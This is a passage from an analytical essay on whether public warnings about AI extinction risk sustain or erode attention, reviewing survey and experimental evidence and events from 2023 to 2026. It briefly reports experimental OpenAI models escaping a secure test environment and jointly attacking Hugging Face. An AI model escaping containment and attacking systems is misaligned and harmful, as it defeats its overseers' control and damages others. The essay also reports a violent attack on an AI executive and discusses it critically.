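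These experiments are good evidence against the distraction claim as it applies to individual readers. They don't test whether warnings distract newspapers or governments, whose attention is more strictly limited because a front page has room for only a few stories and a minister has only so many hours. Ratings of seriousness also don't measure attention, since someone could rate bias and extinction equally serious and then read only about extinction.

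Researchers have mostly tested the finite pool of worry on climate change, with mixed results. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that the pandemic had reduced people's concern about climate change, which respondents called a bigger threat than Covid-19. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of what worries young people, cites other studies in which climate worry, online discussion of the climate and attention to climate news all fell during the pandemic.

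Part of the disagreement may come from whether researchers measured attention or concern. A pandemic displaces other news, but people can stay concerned about the climate without reading about it. If AI is similar, a war or a recession could sharply reduce public attention to it without changing concern, whether or not anyone was issuing warnings.

People rank dangers against each other when asked. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities were more important, and many of them named climate change. The people who cited other priorities make up about 9% of the public, so competition from other problems explains only a small part of the response to the statement.

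### Which messages people find most compelling

A warning can change what people believe without making them do anything. Trippenbach and colleagues, whose search chart seemed to show little curiosity about extinction, also tested which messages would lead people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

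Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and asked the person to pick the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Each person saw each message about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3). A message that people picked as most and least compelling equally often would score about zero.

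Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but according to the results section, it was worst or second worst for most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, it came fourth of six.

This method forces people to choose, which stops them from rating everything highly but also makes the scores relative. Even if all 18 messages would persuade most people to sign a petition, one would still come last. The test shows that Americans found messages about jobs more compelling than messages about extinction, but it can't show that messages about extinction have no effect or put people off.

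Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One storytelling message about an AI therapist did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. What people call compelling also may not predict what they do. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

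Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak result. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety, and that people defend themselves by dismissing the reminder or holding more tightly to their worldview. A message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might therefore catch people's attention and then lead them to reject it.

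The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. If something doubles every year for ten years, it ends up 1,024 times as large. Someone who expects it to keep growing by the first year's amount would guess 11 times. A forecast like "AI 2027", in which AI speeds up its own development, can seem absurd to a reader who expects steady progress.

The third is the self-reference effect, which is that people remember information better when they can relate it to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but a parent can easily imagine a child becoming too attached to a chatbot.

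Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they inferred all three explanations from research on other subjects and didn't test them on AI. The first, terror management theory, also fits their own results poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are as strong a reminder of death as any on the list, yet they did better than the ones about inequality and mental health. In the focus groups, people talking about children kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), a group of laboratories repeated one of the theory's best-known experiments and couldn't reproduce the effect.

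The third explanation fits better, since both leading themes are close to everyday life. A possible counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that Trippenbach and colleagues count as a success in moving the public. They reply that many viewers remembered the Second World War and that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That is plausible, but one could probably find a similar link to experience for any frightening message that turned out to work.

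The test comes from people with a stake in the result. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, as a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. His co-authors came from the foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns about everyday harms to create demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They believe the danger of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But they were recommending a strategy that organisations like theirs would carry out, and the result supports that strategy.

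A more recent test suggests that people may accept a message about catastrophe if something more familiar comes first. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which people turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage. Engagious concluded that conservative and liberal men and women all responded well to an argument for safety rules that began with current problems such as jobs and data centres, moved on to OpenAI's escaped model, and ended with future catastrophe. But focus groups are small, and people who like the first two parts may carry their approval over to the third.

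### What one article or one talk can do

The Existential Risk Observatory, which runs the long series of surveys on public awareness, has also tested how people react to individual news items. In its first test, 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten groups of 50, each saw one article or video about the danger from AI. Before and after, they listed likely causes of human extinction, as in the surveys, and estimated the chance that AI would cause it in the next century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and about 40% of people moved AI up their list or added it.

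The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven news items, and asked how concerned people were on a scale from 0 to 10. Average concern rose after every item, by between 0.7 points for a Fox News video and 1.5 points for items from The Economist and CNN. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets have more effect, because over 80% of readers trusted The Economist and fewer than two-thirds trusted Fox News. That could be right, but the items also differed in length, argument and speaker, and only 50 people saw each one.

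Neither test had a control group. This matters a lot because people who have just read an article about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked to list possible causes of extinction, so their answers may show only that they read the article. A group that read about something else would have shown how much answers change when people are asked the same question twice, and a follow-up survey a month later would have shown how much of the effect lasted.

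In an outreach pilot by Noah C. Wilson, 79% of people reported becoming more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. The pilot has the same weakness to a greater degree, because people were judging their own change of mind and most of them could probably guess which answer he hoped for.

A longer encounter shifted views less than one might expect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction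 or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

Of the 89 people whose two answers Kestin and Soares could match, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time and 6 gave a lower one. The average, counting each range at its midpoint, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look bigger than it was.

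This audience was very unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their median starting estimate was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. About half of the 180 people present didn't complete both surveys. There was again no control group, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after an hour with the book's author. Soares also helped write the paper, so he was measuring the effect of his own talk.

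Newcomers were more likely to raise their estimates than people who already knew the arguments. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimate, compared with 22% of the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered theirs. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the experienced listeners had about as much room to raise theirs.

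This suggests that warnings become less persuasive as people become familiar with them, as we would expect if people respond mainly to arguments they haven't heard before. It doesn't show that people tire of the subject, because those who were hardest to persuade had still come to hear about it again.

One test did include a comparison article. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Each read one randomly assigned text: a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on keeping AI under control, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or the comparison, a Wired article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. They rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI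 are generally overstated".

Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was too small to rule out chance. People who read Aschenbrenner's scenario reacted much like those who read the Wired article. Field thinks experts have settled worldviews that a short text won't change. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect.

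### When fear leads to action and when it leads to avoidance

Psychologists have studied fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. The communication scholar Kim Witte set out the best-known theory, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992).

Witte argued that people judge a frightening message in two steps. They first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge whether the recommended action works and whether they can take it.

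On this theory, frightened people try to control the danger if they see a workable response. A smoker who expects to get cancer, for example, is likely to try to quit if he thinks that quitting would help and that he can do it. Frightened people who see no workable response try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or getting angry with whoever is warning them. More fear makes the first group act more and the second group avoid more.

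Witte's model would predict that many people frightened by warnings about extinction from AI will turn away. The danger is as severe as any could be, and the 2023 statement on extinction gave ordinary readers nothing to do. Even a reader who writes to a politician may doubt that one letter will affect what companies in several countries build. The model would predict less turning away when a warning comes with a specific request, such as support for a particular law.

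There is less evidence for that kind of backfire than the model's popularity suggests. The largest meta-analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015), combined 248 independent samples with 27,372 people in total. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who received the message would rank above about 61% of the comparison group.

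Messages that told people how to respond had a larger effect, as Witte would expect. But messages that didn't still worked to some extent, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals reliably backfired. *Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) had earlier found that frightening people helped only if they believed they could do something about the danger. It drew on a much smaller set of experiments, which varied both the threat and the response and measured what people did.

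An experiment comparing two groups needs about 190 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.29 standard deviations, the size found in the larger meta-analysis. Field had about a ninth as many, and so could easily have missed an effect of that size.

How well this research applies to interest in AI is less clear. Most of the messages concerned familiar health risks with a known remedy, such as a vaccination or a screening test. Participants in laboratory experiments also usually have to read the message. In daily life, a frightened person can scroll past the next warning, and an experiment that ends after one message can't detect that.

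### What repetition does

Warnings can reduce interest more directly through fatigue, which needs only repetition. In an experiment by the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty (1979), students heard the same argument one, three or five times. Agreement rose with moderate repetition and then fell. At first the students had more chances to take in the argument, but then they got bored and began to find fault with it.

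Cacioppo and Petty replayed the same recording within minutes. News about AI changes from month to month, so an audience should tire of it more slowly. The audience might tire faster of a warning whose wording hardly changes, which fits the difference between newcomers and experienced listeners at Harvard.

Health researchers have a related idea called message fatigue. Kim and So (2018), in *How Message Fatigue toward Health Messages Leads to Ineffective Persuasive Outcomes*, found that people who were sick of hearing about obesity paid less attention to a new message about it and resisted it more. Gurr and Metag (2021), in *Examining Avoidance of Ongoing Political Issues in the News*, reported a link between fatigue with a political issue and avoiding news about it. Issue fatigue therefore seems real. But these researchers mostly asked people how tired they already were and didn't control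 how many messages they received, so someone who never cared about the subject could also report being tired of it.

More people are also avoiding news in general. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, 40% of respondents across nearly 50 countries said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. Much of this increase must have causes other than AI. A fall in reading about AI could be part of this wider trend, and a study of AI news alone would not show this.

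### Alarming messages about climate change

Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether to frighten people. Climate change resembles AI risk more than smoking does, because one person can do little about it and the worst harm lies in the future.

In *Fear Won't Do It*, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) studied how people in Britain responded to different images of climate change. Frightening images caught people's attention and made the problem seem important, but they also tended to make people feel helpless or remote from it. Images connected with everyday life made people feel more able to do something. This is close to what Trippenbach and colleagues argue about AI, and it suggests that the same message could raise attention and lower willingness to act.

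Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, found a clearer case of backfire. They gave people articles about global warming that ended either with dire consequences or with possible solutions. Readers who believed strongly that the world is just became more sceptical about global warming after reading the dire version, presumably because the suffering of innocent people contradicted that belief. The samples were small and the effect depended on the reader's beliefs, so the study isn't a good guide to how a whole population would react.

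A far larger experiment had more mixed results. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*, tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One of these, a "doom and gloom" text meant to cause negative emotions, increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12 percentage points, more than any other approach. Others were slightly better at strengthening beliefs and support for climate policy. None of the eleven got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several got them to do less.

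The sharing result matters most to the question of interest in AI, because sharing is a form of attention. It supports the idea that frightening messages spread, which helps explain how a warning like Jacob Coxon's could reach a huge audience even if few readers acted on it. But participants decided whether to share straight after reading, and people who would share one gloomy text might well ignore such texts after seeing several.

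### Whether false alarms make people ignore the next one

Jones argues that inflated warnings make people distrust later ones, which is often called the "cry wolf" effect. Tornado warnings are a good test of this because American forecasters issue them often, about three-quarters are false alarms, and researchers can compare places where false alarms are common with places where they are rare.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After adjusting for differences such as tornado strength, they found that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. The most likely explanation is that some residents had stopped taking shelter.

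Surveys have produced conflicting results. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves after a warning. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such link. In both studies, people's impressions of how often warnings were wrong had little relation to the actual rate in their county.

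False alarms probably do some damage, but many people still respond after years of warnings that are wrong three times out of four. If the public is as forgiving about AI, a few exaggerated warnings shouldn't destroy its trust.

However, the comparison has a serious weakness, because a tornado warning names a place and a time and can be checked within an hour, while most warnings about extinction have no date. The people who give undated warnings can't be proved wrong in the same way, but they also never gain the credibility that forecasters earn when a tornado arrives. The cry-wolf argument applies best to dated predictions, such as a forecast that AI will reach some ability by a certain year. People also mostly don't seem to keep an accurate count of false alarms, so warnings about AI could lose credibility because critics call them false, whether or not they are.

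### What a better experiment would need

To find out whether warnings reduce or sustain interest, researchers would have to randomly assign who receives them, repeat them over several weeks, and measure attention some weeks after the last one. None of the AI message tests described above did all three.

Researchers could send people one article a week for eight weeks. One group would get warnings about extinction from AI, a second would get the same warnings with something practical to do, a third would get ordinary AI news, and a fourth would get news about another subject. A month after the last article, everyone would visit the same news page, and the researchers would record who opens a story about AI. Recording what people open is better than asking whether they are interested, because they may say what they think the researchers want to hear.

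People who received warnings should open fewer AI stories than people who received ordinary AI news if warnings tire or frighten them, and more if warnings sustain interest. If people are tired of AI as a subject, both groups should open fewer AI stories than people who read about something else. Under Witte's model, warnings that gave people something to do should also put off fewer of them.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 40% of the people who got ordinary AI news open an AI story, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 35% among those who got warnings. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

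n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.40 and *p*₂ = 0.35, this gives about 1,470 people per group. Dubèl and colleagues lost 38% of their respondents between the second wave and the fifth. With similar losses, the researchers would need to recruit nearly 2,400 people for each group, or about 9,500 in all. They would also have to follow up the people who stopped opening the weekly articles, because they are the most likely to be tired of the subject.

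Even then, people would be reading alone, while real warnings spread through friends, television and arguments online. King, Schneer and White (2017) avoided this problem in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. They persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on chosen policy subjects, and randomly selected which of two weeks the stories ran. Over the following week, the extra social media posts about each subject equalled about 63% of a normal day's discussion. Researchers could use the same method for AI if outlets agreed to run stories with an extinction warning in some randomly chosen weeks and stories without one in others. They would also need to count posts for a month or two instead of a week.

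## Three periods in which interest cooled or returned, 2023 to 2026

Three periods since 2023 give some idea of how warnings spread across a country: the surge of spring 2023 and the backlash that followed, the disappointment with AI in late 2025, and the alarm of 2026.

Three cases are a small sample, and they are easy to pick in hindsight because something memorable happened in each. Weeks when a warning came out and nothing followed are easier to forget. Each case also had several causes, so the order of events can be evidence against an explanation but can't show how much each cause contributed.

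### The surge of spring 2023

The first widespread alarm came from a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which the chatbot urged him to end his marriage. Microsoft's chief technology officer called the story one of the most-read in the newspaper's history. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's *2023*, published in Techdirt, describes it as a turning point, after which news outlets competed for the most outlandish headline.

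The main warnings came later, from the pause letter in March to the statement on extinction in May. The cover of TIME magazine's 12 June issue read "THE END OF HUMANITY". But many people who signed the pause letter didn't think AI threatened humanity's survival and wanted to draw attention to other risks.

Some campaigners thought they had won, including Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, who said that "AI extinction fears have largely won the public debate." Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the pause letter, took part in a US Senate forum on AI, and the House of Lords invited another campaigner, who doubted that humanity would survive the century.

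News coverage of AI kept growing through the warnings, at least until the end of May, while searches about extinction peaked that month and soon fell. The order best fits a common cause, the new chatbots, which alarmed researchers and gave journalists something to write about. The warnings may then have added to the coverage. Weiss-Blatt is hostile to the campaigners, but she also thinks excitement and alarm grew together, because inflated hopes for AI helped to inflate the fears.

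### The backlash of 2024

A year later, Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt that the panic had "reached a peak and then fell down". She had ended her 2023 article by saying that the campaign might backfire and that she hoped for a reckoning. She was therefore looking for signs of one, and almost all the signs she found were political.

Her first example is the European Union's AI Act, which negotiators agreed in December 2023. Gabriele Mazzini, the act's lead author, later said that the regulatory bar might be too high. In a September 2024 report, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, complained that rules were especially hard on young technology companies. Someone could share these objections to cost and legal uncertainty and still believe the warnings. The European Commission had proposed the act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so fear of extinction can explain only some of its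 later additions.

The second example is SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required companies to take precautions against catastrophic harm from the largest AI models and held them liable if they didn't. Groups worried about existential risk supported it. Academics and start-up founders formed a coalition against it, arguing that it would stifle research and open-source software (code that anyone may use and change). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and called for workable rules based on evidence.

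This is the strongest evidence that warnings produced a backlash against the people who issued them. Companies and researchers could ignore open letters about the danger, but a bill with penalties gave them a reason to organise. This resembles the third stage of Downs's cycle, when people realise what they would have to give up to solve a problem, except that here the people who realised it were mostly in the industry.

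Still, most of California's legislators had voted for the bill before the governor vetoed it. A year later the state passed another AI safety bill, SB 53, which Obsolete calls the first major one in the United States. The change was clearer in Washington. Donald Trump won the November 2024 election and chose officials who cared more about American technology companies than about warnings about AI, though voters had many other reasons to elect him.

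Losing political favour is different from losing public interest. News coverage of AI peaked in October 2024, the month after the veto of SB 1047. Pew found Americans about as concerned in 2024 as in 2023, and more of them had heard a lot about AI. The best evidence of fading concern comes from Gallup, which found that fewer people thought AI did more harm than good in 2025 than in 2023. But the fight over SB 1047 is unlikely to explain that fall, because few Americans outside the industry probably followed it closely.

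The campaigners' demands did grow, from a six-month pause in the 2023 letter to a 20-year pause in a 2024 proposal called "A Narrow Path". We would expect this if people make stronger claims to win back a shrinking audience. But different groups wrote the two documents, and the companies had ignored the smaller request.

The campaigners also had more money. Weiss-Blatt estimates that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations, had provided $1.6 billion for work on existential risk from AI. Her total includes a cryptocurrency donation worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute. Groups with that much funding would probably have published more proposals regardless of public interest.

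The year's best-known warnings, the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI, drew a modest audience. Lichtenberg suggests that much of the public had seen OpenAI's earlier boardroom crisis as an internal company story. If people saw the resignations the same way, they paid little attention more because they didn't recognize them as warnings than because they were tired of warnings.

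### The hype correction of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after unusually bold promises. Altman said it felt like "a PhD-level expert" in every subject and made him feel useless. The model scored well on standard tests, but it had technical bugs. OpenAI also angered users by suddenly withdrawing its older models, a decision it soon reversed. Many people thought GPT-5 was worse than its predecessor in everyday use.

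Businesses were disappointed too. MIT Technology Review's *The great AI hype correction of 2025* (2025) describes a "year of reckoning" in which surveys found that companies' adoption of AI was stalling and that many projects never got past the trial stage. Investors and commentators argued about whether AI was a financial bubble.

This period seems to give the strongest support to the view that people warn more loudly as hype fades. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September, a month after GPT-5. Campaigners published a call for international "red lines" later that month and a statement asking for a ban on superintelligence in October. In December, Obsolete presented interviews with 20 people who study or promote AI safety, and they were as committed as ever.

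The dates support this view less than they seem to, because the book must have been finished before the disappointment with GPT-5. The two appeals of September and October did come afterwards. But the Future of Life Institute, which organised the October statement, also organised the pause letter at the height of the 2023 boom, so it doesn't issue warnings only during slumps.

The interviewees' answers count against the view more strongly. Most had become slightly less worried about the near future and now expected dangerous systems somewhat later than they had a year before. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade. Stuart Russell said that his case had never depended on the danger being imminent. People trying to win back an audience would be more likely to say that the danger was closer than that it was further away.

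The interviews also appeared because MIT Technology Review was preparing a set of articles on the correction and asked a journalist to find out how safety advocates were taking it. So the disappointment helped put warnings into print, but through an editor's choice of subject. The 20 interviewees were committed to the cause, and a journalist who sought out such people would be less likely to meet anyone who had given up.

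People warning about AI danger did have reason to feel that they were being listened to less. David Sacks, the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, said "The Doomer narratives were wrong," and a White House colleague called the idea of imminent human-level AI a harmful distraction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of "AI 2027", thought that AI policy was getting worse. But SB 53 passed that same autumn, and some members of Congress were newly interested in the danger.

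It isn't clear that public attention to AI fell. According to Obsolete, talk of a bubble "overwhelmed the discourse", so people were still talking about AI, but now about its finances. The measured decline in headlines came earlier, in the first half of 2025. The share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction was higher in December 2025 than in April 2024.

Enthusiasm probably fell, and the simplest explanation is that GPT-5 didn't live up to what was promised, as in Gartner's hype cycle. The warnings continued because the people giving them had reasons that didn't depend on GPT-5. Their warnings may also have stood out more because fewer people were making grand promises.

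### Coxon's resignation and the surge of September 2026

Warnings, including Mrinank Sharma's resignation post in February, drew little notice in the first half of 2026. In March the Oscar-winning director Daniel Roher released *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the dangers of AI, and was disappointed by its impact.

In July OpenAI reported that experimental models had escaped from a secure testing environment, reached the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site where programmers store code. Employees of AI companies then signed the letter on pacing development. Americans were also increasingly angry about data centres and, that summer, about the spread of AI surveillance cameras.

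Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces his post and a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, though he thought the risk from current models was low.

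The warning spread far beyond the people who usually follow AI. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times as *America's great AI freakout has begun*, describes people asking about AI at a Bible study group in Miami and a school hockey game in New Jersey. Palisade, which depends mostly on grants, suddenly received several individual donations, one for $40,000. Nate Soares said of his own warnings, "The message never broke containment until now."

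The table gives the main audience figures. The Wikipedia and book figures come from the Wall Street Journal report, the search figure from Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*, and the number of views from Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*.

| What people did | September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Saw Coxon's post on X | More than 170 million views |
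| Read Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI | More than ten times as many page views as before, a record for the article |
| Bought *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | More copies on 9 September than in a usual week |
| Searched Google for "will AI kill us all?" | More than 5,000% above August |

Each figure has weaknesses. X counts a view each time the post appears on someone's screen, so the total includes people who scroll past it and counts people twice if they see it twice. A rise of 5,000% means 51 times as many searches, but that could be from 10 to 510 or from 10,000 to 510,000. The book figure implies sales at more than seven times the usual daily rate, but that rate might also be low.

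But the measures have different flaws, and they all rose at the same time. Opening an encyclopedia article or buying a book also takes more effort than scrolling past a post. Together, these measures are much better evidence of a surge in attention than the number of views alone.

The same article in the Independent reports that searches for "water purification tablets" and "how to make stone tools" rose by more than 500%, and links the rise to fear of AI. That link is doubtful because the analysis came from Nibble, a learning app, and people search for survival equipment for many reasons, including wars and power cuts.

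The attention then led to more warnings. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job* (Charles, 2026) reported that by 16 September a safety researcher at Google DeepMind had also resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. If people warned mainly because nobody was listening, we would expect fewer warnings as attention grew.

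### Whether attention has fallen since September

Attention to Coxon's warning has almost certainly fallen from its peak, because few people read about a resignation every day for three months. It is much less certain that attention to AI as a whole has fallen, because the dramatic figures all describe September and don't show what happened afterward.

The November elections competed with AI for news coverage. On 5 November METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published a report on Anthropic. It concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the report came out while the elections dominated the news. This fits Downs's point about competition between issues, and it could happen without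 anyone being tired of AI.

In early December AI was back in the headlines. Phillips's *Call Me A Radical* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Two days later Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and asked the Senate for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) described Anthropic as "halting" development of its most advanced models, a much larger step than a delay.

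bignews.day's *Bernie Sanders declares AI a national emergency*, a page on a small site that tracks news stories, counted nine front pages carrying the speech at once by 5 p.m. that day. Four were from left-leaning outlets, four from right-leaning ones and one from the centre. The number was still rising at the time of the count. It shows that a warning could still make national news three months after Coxon's. But it covers one story on one day, and showing a decline would require the same count for September.

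Other alarms that winter had little to do with extinction. TechCentral.ie mentions reports that AI might soon break the encryption that protects banks and governments, and a warning from the US National Security Agency about a "significant threat" to information security. If people followed these stories, attention to AI may have stayed steady while attention to extinction fell.

The warnings became more urgent after September. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo, who now expected AI to start improving itself explosively in 2027 "after all". It also quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who thought there was a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people. Mother Jones says such short timescales are unusual even among people worried about extinction.

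This order of events fits the idea that warnings reflect fading interest better than anything in late 2025 does, since the September peak had passed and the elections were taking up the news. But METR's findings could explain the warnings instead, and a comparison with 2025 favours that explanation. Safety researchers said the danger was further off after GPT-5 disappointed people, and closer when METR found faster progress. If they were mainly responding to a lack of attention, they should have become more alarmed both times.

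The comparison rests on a few prominent people, and the new evidence was incomplete. Anthropic had removed the most important data from METR's report before publication, saying the data could help competitors. OpenAI then published research with more data and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. The researchers may have overreacted to METR's report, but their warnings would still have followed news about AI more closely than they followed the size of the audience.

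### Why this warning spread when others hadn't

Coxon's argument was not new. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a similar warning in 2014. More senior people than Coxon had also left AI companies and said much the same. The difference must therefore come from the circumstances or the way the warning spread.

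The attack on Hugging Face is the most obvious candidate. Coxon called it a "warning shot" in the post, and an executive at a cybersecurity company told the Wall Street Journal that the attack and the posts together had changed how customers talked about AI. After the attack, people who warned that AI systems might escape human control could point to a real example, which Sharma couldn't do in February.

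But the attack became public in July, and the surge came in September. If the incident alone had been enough, people should have started searching for and reading about extinction sooner. An incident plus a warning wasn't enough either. The July letter combined the two and had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Anthropic's co-founders, but it drew far less notice than one junior researcher did.

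Perhaps a man quitting his job makes a better story than a letter. Coxon was also blunter than the letter, which had asked the government for tools to pace development. Hubinger and other Anthropic employees backed him publicly while still working there, which made it hard to dismiss him as one unhappy employee.

Professional help may have mattered too. An investigation by Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley, claims that a communications firm with clients in AI safety worked with Coxon on media appearances, according to Asianet Newsable. Coxon had answered "Not at all" when asked on Fox News whether he had worked with others on his campaign. The Wall Street Journal's profile of him, republished by Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, reports that he decided to leave on his own, then sought advice from friends and safety advocates, who quickly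 amplified his post.

If the claim about the firm is right, Coxon's answer was misleading and some of his interviews were less spontaneous than they looked. But the claim still wouldn't explain most of the difference, because campaigners had been paying for publicity for years and none of it had produced 170 million views.

Luck is a less satisfying but serious explanation for why some warnings spread more than others. Lichtenberg describes research on information cascades, in which people copy what others have visibly done and give less weight to their own judgement. A minor detail, such as which accounts share a post first, can decide whether a cascade starts. Two almost identical warnings could therefore reach very different numbers of people, and people would come up with reasons for the difference afterwards.

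Of the four explanations, a common cause explains much of what happened in 2026, because the summer's incidents alarmed the researchers and prepared the public. But it doesn't explain why attention jumped in the same week as Coxon's post. The post itself very probably raised attention to AI, at least for a few weeks. This supports the idea that warnings sustain interest more strongly than anything in 2023 or 2025 does, though a jump in one month doesn't show that interest will last.

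The period is also evidence against the idea that people lose interest in warnings after hearing them repeatedly. By September 2026 the public had heard warnings for more than three years, and the latest drew the largest response. Some people may still have stopped paying attention, but a larger number of new people could hide that loss.

### Violence and apocalyptic language

In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Before the attack, the suspect told journalists making a podcast that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". His manifesto included a list of AI executives to kill.

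In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that apocalyptic language contributes to anti-tech violence because people who expect a catastrophe are more willing to take risks and to accept extreme acts that might prevent it. Abrams cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. Islamic State and some white supremacist groups have used apocalyptic ideas in similar ways.

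The suspect's own words make it likely that his fear of AI was part of his motive. They don't show where he got the fear, or whether calmer public statements would have prevented it. Abrams also mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed they were living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, and almost none of them are violent, so an apocalyptic belief alone is a poor guide to what a person will do.

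Even if only one person in ten million responded to a warning with violence, an audience of 100 million would include ten such people. Weiss-Blatt raised this worry in 2024, when she wrote that some followers of the movement were playing with the idea of killing AI developers. She noted that the protest groups PauseAI and StopAI forbid even jokes about violence, but she wanted stronger condemnation.

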